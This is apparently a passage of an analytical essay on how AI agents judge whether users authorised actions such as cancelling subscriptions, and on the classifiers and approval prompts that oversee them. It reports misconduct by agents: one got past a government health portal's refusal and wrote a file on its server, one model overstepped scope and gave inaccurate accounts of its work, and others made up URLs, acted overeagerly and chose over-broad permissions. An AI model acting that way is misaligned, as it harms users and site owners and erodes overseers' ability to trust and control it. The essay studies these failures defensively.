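The reply was that nobody can rely on the model alone. A participant writing as "aaj" proposed fixed outer limits, such as the set of sites where an agent may act for a given request, with model-based defences for choices within those limits. Google published a similar design less than a month later. A critic of the proposal answered that a site can still do harm within the limits. For example, if the user allows purchases up to a certain price, a shop can learn which sales pitch works on the agent and use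 it on everyone who has the same agent.

One suggestion is that the user grant read and action access at the start of a task, for instance to her mail, and that the browser treat her as signed out everywhere else. This would limit both the accounts the agent can reach and how often it interrupts her. To compare her five providers, she could grant read access to those accounts. For this to be reliable, each provider would have to issue a session that its server accepts only for reading, so that even opening a badly built "Cancel" link could change nothing.

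## Acting on explicit and on inferred instructions, 2025 and 2026

An agent can't cancel a subscription in a read-only session. If the user wants to cancel one, the agent, or a program that checks it, has to work out from her words which changes she has allowed. An instruction is explicit if she names the action, as in "cancel my newspaper subscription", and inferred if she doesn't name it but the agent concludes that she wants it or would allow it. The agent may be wrong, since someone who asks which subscription is cheapest to leave may only be curious, or preparing to ask for a discount.

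### Four grades of authority

An agent may have four kinds of reason for thinking it is allowed to do something, listed here from strongest to weakest.

- **The user named the action.** This covers the object as well as the verb. If she has two newspapers and says "cancel my newspaper", she has not named either.
- **The task requires the step.** To compare five subscriptions, the agent has to read five account pages, and she would be annoyed if it asked about each one. But opening "Cancel" to find the fee is not required if the provider's help page lists it.
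- **The agent infers a preference.** The user has always chosen the cheapest plan, so the agent may guess that she would accept a cheaper annual one. This is reason enough to put that plan at the top of a list, but a poor reason to order it, because she could settle the matter by answering one question.
- **Text on a page calls for the action.** This gives the agent no authority at all. When an attacker wrote the text, following it is prompt injection, but a provider's honest advertisement has no more right to give the agent orders.

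Text on a page can still be good evidence of what a link does, as with the provider's help page on "Cancel".

Even when a task requires a step, the user can only pass on permissions that she has herself. If the task needs a document on someone else's server and the owner refuses access, the agent still has no right to it.

The table applies the grades to two requests. "Ask" means the agent needs the user's approval before it opens the link, and "barred" means it should not open the link and has no reason to ask her about it.

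| Link or button | "Which subscription is cheapest to leave?" | "Cancel my newspaper" |
|---|---|---|
| "Details" | Open, as a required step | Open for the newspaper, as a required step |
| The newspaper's "Cancel" link | Ask, unless there is good evidence that it only shows the fee | Open, as the named action |
| A final button that ends the newspaper subscription for a $40 fee | Barred, because she asked for a comparison | Ask, because she may not know about the fee |
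| "Cancel" on the other four accounts | Ask, unless there is good evidence that it only shows the fee | Barred |
| "Pause" and "Sign out" | Barred | Barred |
| A banner urging customers to switch to an annual plan | Barred, as text on a page | Barred, as text on a page |

Even when she has explicitly asked the agent to cancel, it should read "Details" first. If the site cancels immediately, clicking "Cancel" might trigger the $40 charge before the agent has seen any mention of it.

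The agent can end its comparison by offering to cancel the cheapest subscription. This doesn't interrupt her, and if she says yes, the agent has an explicit instruction.

### What developers tell their agents

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. In the version of 27 October, OpenAI (2025) lists ways to limit the harm from a model's errors, including controlling side effects, staying within bounds, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a "chain of command" determines which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. It also explains that when a request leaves details open, OpenAI expects an agent to fill them in on its own while carefully controlling its effects on the real world.

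That works when the details are minor, such as whether to sort the five subscriptions by fee or by name. But other details can cost the user money. If she says "cancel my newspaper before it renews", the agent has to choose a day, and on some sites cancelling today would forfeit three weeks she has already paid for.

Anthropic applies a stricter rule in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a classifier, itself a language model, approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier must judge whether the user authorised an action, not just whether the action relates to her goal. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until she says otherwise. For example, "can we fix this?" is a question rather than an order, and "clean up my branches" does not authorise the agent to delete a batch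 of branches (separate lines of work on the same code).

In another of Anthropic's examples, which resembles the newspaper request, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic wants the classifier to block this, because the agent may have picked the wrong job, which may belong to someone else.

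The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and withholds tool results so that hostile text on a page can't reach it. The classifier therefore doesn't have the information to determine whether the agent found a job's number in a list or made it up. On the account page, it would receive a request for "/subscriptions/17/cancel" but not which subscription has that number.

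Claude Code can read files in this mode without the classifier's approval, because reading a file changes nothing. The classifier does check web fetches. Anthropic may have intended this check to prevent data leaks rather than side effects, but it is still more cautious than *WebOperator*, which treats every link as safe.

An agent can also make an inferred instruction look like an explicit one. When Claude Code hands part of a task to a helper agent, the helper receives the main agent's instruction as if the user had written it. For example, if the main agent infers that the user wants to cancel her newspaper, it might tell a helper to cancel subscription 17. To a classifier that checked only the helper, this would look like a direct order from the user. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the instruction at the handover, when it can still identify the instruction as the main agent's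 own choice.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in tests in realistic browsing and office settings, GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data, take excessive access or get around controls. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short version published on 3 September 2026, the day Astra was released, makes the same claim without figures and does not report how often either model asked for confirmation. Astra may have made fewer unwanted purchases because it asked more often, or because it attempted fewer purchases.

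OpenAI does give figures for a related test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, without OpenAI's standard safeguards, Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, for instance because nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

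### Agents that do more than the user asked

In *Agents on a LEASH*, Michelson, Bibal and Minton (2026) describe what they call the "Don't Press the Red Button" problem. If a developer states a task broadly, the agent can choose its own steps, and one of them may have serious effects that nobody intended. Their example is the *Journal of AI Research*, whose staff check every submitted paper for formal requirements, such as the right file type and a complete list of authors. An agent doing this work is signed in with special rights, and the journal never wants it to press "Reject" by accident.

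They gave the task to Comet, an agent browser made by Perplexity, as a single written request. Because they did not trust it on the live site, they ran it three times on a private copy with five sample papers. Comet judged all five papers correctly in one run. In another it scored 60%, because it could not load the PDF files properly. In the remaining run it got stuck on one PDF and never finished. It made up six web addresses and tried to open them, and also tried to call a programming interface. The addresses did not exist, so the server returned errors, but on the live site an invented address might have deleted or rejected a paper.

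Three runs of one product are too few to show how often this happens, and Michelson and colleagues, who were comparing Comet with their own system, call the comparison illustrative. They also worry that repeated requests for missing pages could overload a server, which seems far-fetched for six requests in about six minutes. But nobody had tried to mislead Comet, and its task was only to check papers. It began guessing addresses because it could not open a file it needed.

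Their own system, LEASH, replaces the broad request with a list of very small tasks, and has the agent check the page before and after each one. For example, the agent confirms that the page has a user name box before typing in it, and that the box contains the right name afterwards. If a check fails, the agent stops. On the live site, LEASH made 91 decisions in about two weeks, and human reviewers found 82 of them correct. It enters its decisions in a spreadsheet for a person to act on, and doesn't accept or reject papers itself.

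With LEASH, the developer names nearly every step, so the agent has little left to infer. This is practical for a journal that checks every paper the same way, but a lot of work for a user with accounts at five different providers. The checks would not help much with "Cancel" either, because the agent would confirm that the link was there before clicking it and find out only afterwards that the subscription had ended.

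Even on small tasks, the agent sometimes made judgments it had been told not to make. Authors had to answer three questions when they submitted a paper, and the prompt told the agent to check that the answers existed without judging their quality. It wrongly reported a problem with the answers in 3 of 16 cases, often because it had judged their quality anyway. A reviewer could easily correct these errors, since the agent had only written in a spreadsheet.

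Michelson and colleagues did not measure whether LEASH caused fewer side effects. They explain that a single task can involve hundreds of interactions, and someone would have to check each one for unintended changes. People may also disagree about which unrequested clicks are harmful. The researchers regard a standard test of safety from side effects as an open problem.

Anthropic has tested its classifier on real cases of a closely related problem, which it calls overeagerness. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve of. If an agent opened "Cancel" to look for the fee and ended the subscription by doing so, it would instead have made an honest mistake about what the action would do. It would be overeager if it ended the cheapest subscription because the user seemed to want to leave.

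The test used 52 overeager actions from real sessions at Anthropic, each of which an employee had refused or someone had flagged later. The classifier let 17% of them through, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. It mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

Anthropic could make the classifier stricter by using only its first stage, a quick filter, and skipping the slower review of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone would have missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls. In a session with 200 ordinary calls, it would block 17 needlessly, instead of about one with both stages.

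In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) as permission to overwrite the code's recorded history, which the user had not mentioned. In other cases it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Better predictions of an action's effects would not correct these errors, because the classifier had already identified the danger. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

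Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous. The question about which subscription is cheapest to cancel leaves the user's intent ambiguous.

The evidence on text found on a page is more encouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test by an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models running with the classifier. Without it, the average success rate was 0.09%, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its own automatic reviewer, followed 5.83% of them. Anthropic commissioned the test, and the attackers had tuned their texts against an older Claude model. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks in the company's own tests,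 compared with 96.23% for its predecessor.

These tests used texts written to cause serious harm, such as fraud or data theft. They don't show whether an agent would decline a provider's ordinary suggestion to switch to an annual plan, which looks much more like something the user might want.

### Whether people read what they approve

Information about a website, however complete, can't show whether the user wants to cancel her newspaper subscription or only wants to know what cancelling would cost. The best argument for asking her is that she can answer in one word, though this assumes she reads the question.

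Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic. An earlier figure was 93%. Most of the requests concern safe, routine commands that an attentive user would also approve, so a high rate does not prove that people are careless. The comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests about single actions. Part of this difference may be because people reject plans for reasons other than safety, such as preferring another approach.

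Anthropic also directly tested whether people pay attention to permission requests. Its research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who were told they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The table breaks this down; its two figures for cases of agreement are calculated from Anthropic's totals.

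| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the tester and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after more than 50 requests. Fatigue therefore explains part of the problem, but they refused few even at the start. Some may not have recognised the danger in a technical command, and none had anything to lose, because they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Anthropic was also testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want the classifier to do better than the testers.

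For these reasons, the result may not apply to the user with the subscriptions. She needs no technical knowledge to understand the question "End your newspaper subscription now?", and she would lose something by answering carelessly. She would probably read the question if the agent asked it once in an afternoon, but if the agent asked before every link on five accounts, she might well stop reading by the third.

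Anthropic also compared manual approval with the classifier in real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, rating how much harm each had caused and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the classifier. The figures cover only flagged sessions, and users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in their tasks and habits.

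Acting on these results, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. The agent returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Plans and standing permissions

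An agent can ask less often by asking about the whole task at the start. For the comparison, it might propose to read "Details" on all five accounts and the providers' public help pages, change nothing, and ask the user again if a fee is missing. The user then reads one short plan instead of answering ten or more questions. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people do examine such plans, at least when they are programmers and the plan is for their own code.

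A plan can cover only what the agent foresees. If the agent finds that three of the five providers show the fee only after a click on "Cancel", it has to ask her again. It can ask about all three at once whether she wants to continue, warning that the buttons may lead to the fee but that one of them might end the subscription immediately. An agent that treated her approval of the plan as approval of every step the comparison turned out to need would repeat the classifier's mistake with "clean up the PR".

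A user can also give a standing permission, which covers an action every time it comes up. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting it run certain commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow a general tool such as Python, which can do almost anything. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

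People presumably write such broad rules because narrow ones keep failing to cover the next command. In its automatic mode, Claude Code keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a program that tidies code, and sets aside those that would permit anything. A browser could likewise keep "Open the 'Details' pages of these five accounts this week", which is narrow enough to be safe on most sites, and set aside "Use my newspaper's website", which would also permit clicking "Cancel".

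Software can also check whether a permission is broader than the user requested. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. A classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

### The Medicare portal

An agent can cause a breach just by reading data, as an OpenAI agent did in June 2026. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament in November, the agent's task was to research medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it obtained both public and non-public data from another, Services Australia, through that agency's website of statistics on Medicare, the country's public health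 insurance programme.

BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the portal refused the agent's request and the agent then got around the restriction. At the time, OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. Officials told the press that the agent also accessed three other government sites, but that this access was authorised and limited to public information.

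In its e-mail to Services Australia, OpenAI wrote that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and obtained a list of files. It also went beyond reading by creating a small test file on the server, which it then read back. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or passwords, or had deleted anything. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models "took actions we did not intend" while trying to look up answers.

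An agent asked to research medical spending is plainly authorised to read published statistics. It may have needed the other files to answer its question fully, but neither OpenAI nor anyone who set the task could give it permission to open them, and the portal's refusal showed that the owner had not given it. HTTP's clause about side effects that the client did not request doesn't excuse the agent either, because it continued after being refused.

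A rule that allows all reading and holds back all writing would at best have prevented only the test file. An agent that reads ahead therefore also needs a rule to stop following a path when it reaches a sign-in form or an "access denied" page. Otherwise, an agent using tree search would try to get around such a page as it would any other obstacle.

Requiring the agent to ask for confirmation would probably not have helped, because an agent in training usually has no user to answer. No one noticed the breach when it happened on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI notified Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The message went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it the next day.

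### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026, but dropped the plan in late September after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its work to the user.

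Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which follows a report in the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model sometimes continued with a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had or had not done. The press reports do not describe the tasks in these tests or how often the model overstepped, so they don't show whether it ignored clear limits or made doubtful inferences from vague requests.

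The same model had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain told the *Journal* that it is hard to find the right balance between keeping an agent within its scope and letting it push through obstacles. A missing fee and a refused page are both obstacles to an agent, so training that rewards it for finding the fee may also make it more likely to open "Cancel".

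Weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra never left its scope in the test on difficult tasks. The setback with its successor suggests that a good result for one model is weak evidence about the next, even within the same family. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The company said the new model's slides and documents follow the user's directions more closely, but the article gives no result for staying within scope.

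Inaccurate reports also weaken confirmation, because the user usually approves the agent's own description of its next action. If the agent describes a click on "Cancel" as "checking the fee", she may unknowingly approve the end of her subscription. The browser could instead write the question, based on the request it is about to send. That question would be accurate, but it might include only the address the agent is about to open, such as "/subscriptions/17/cancel".
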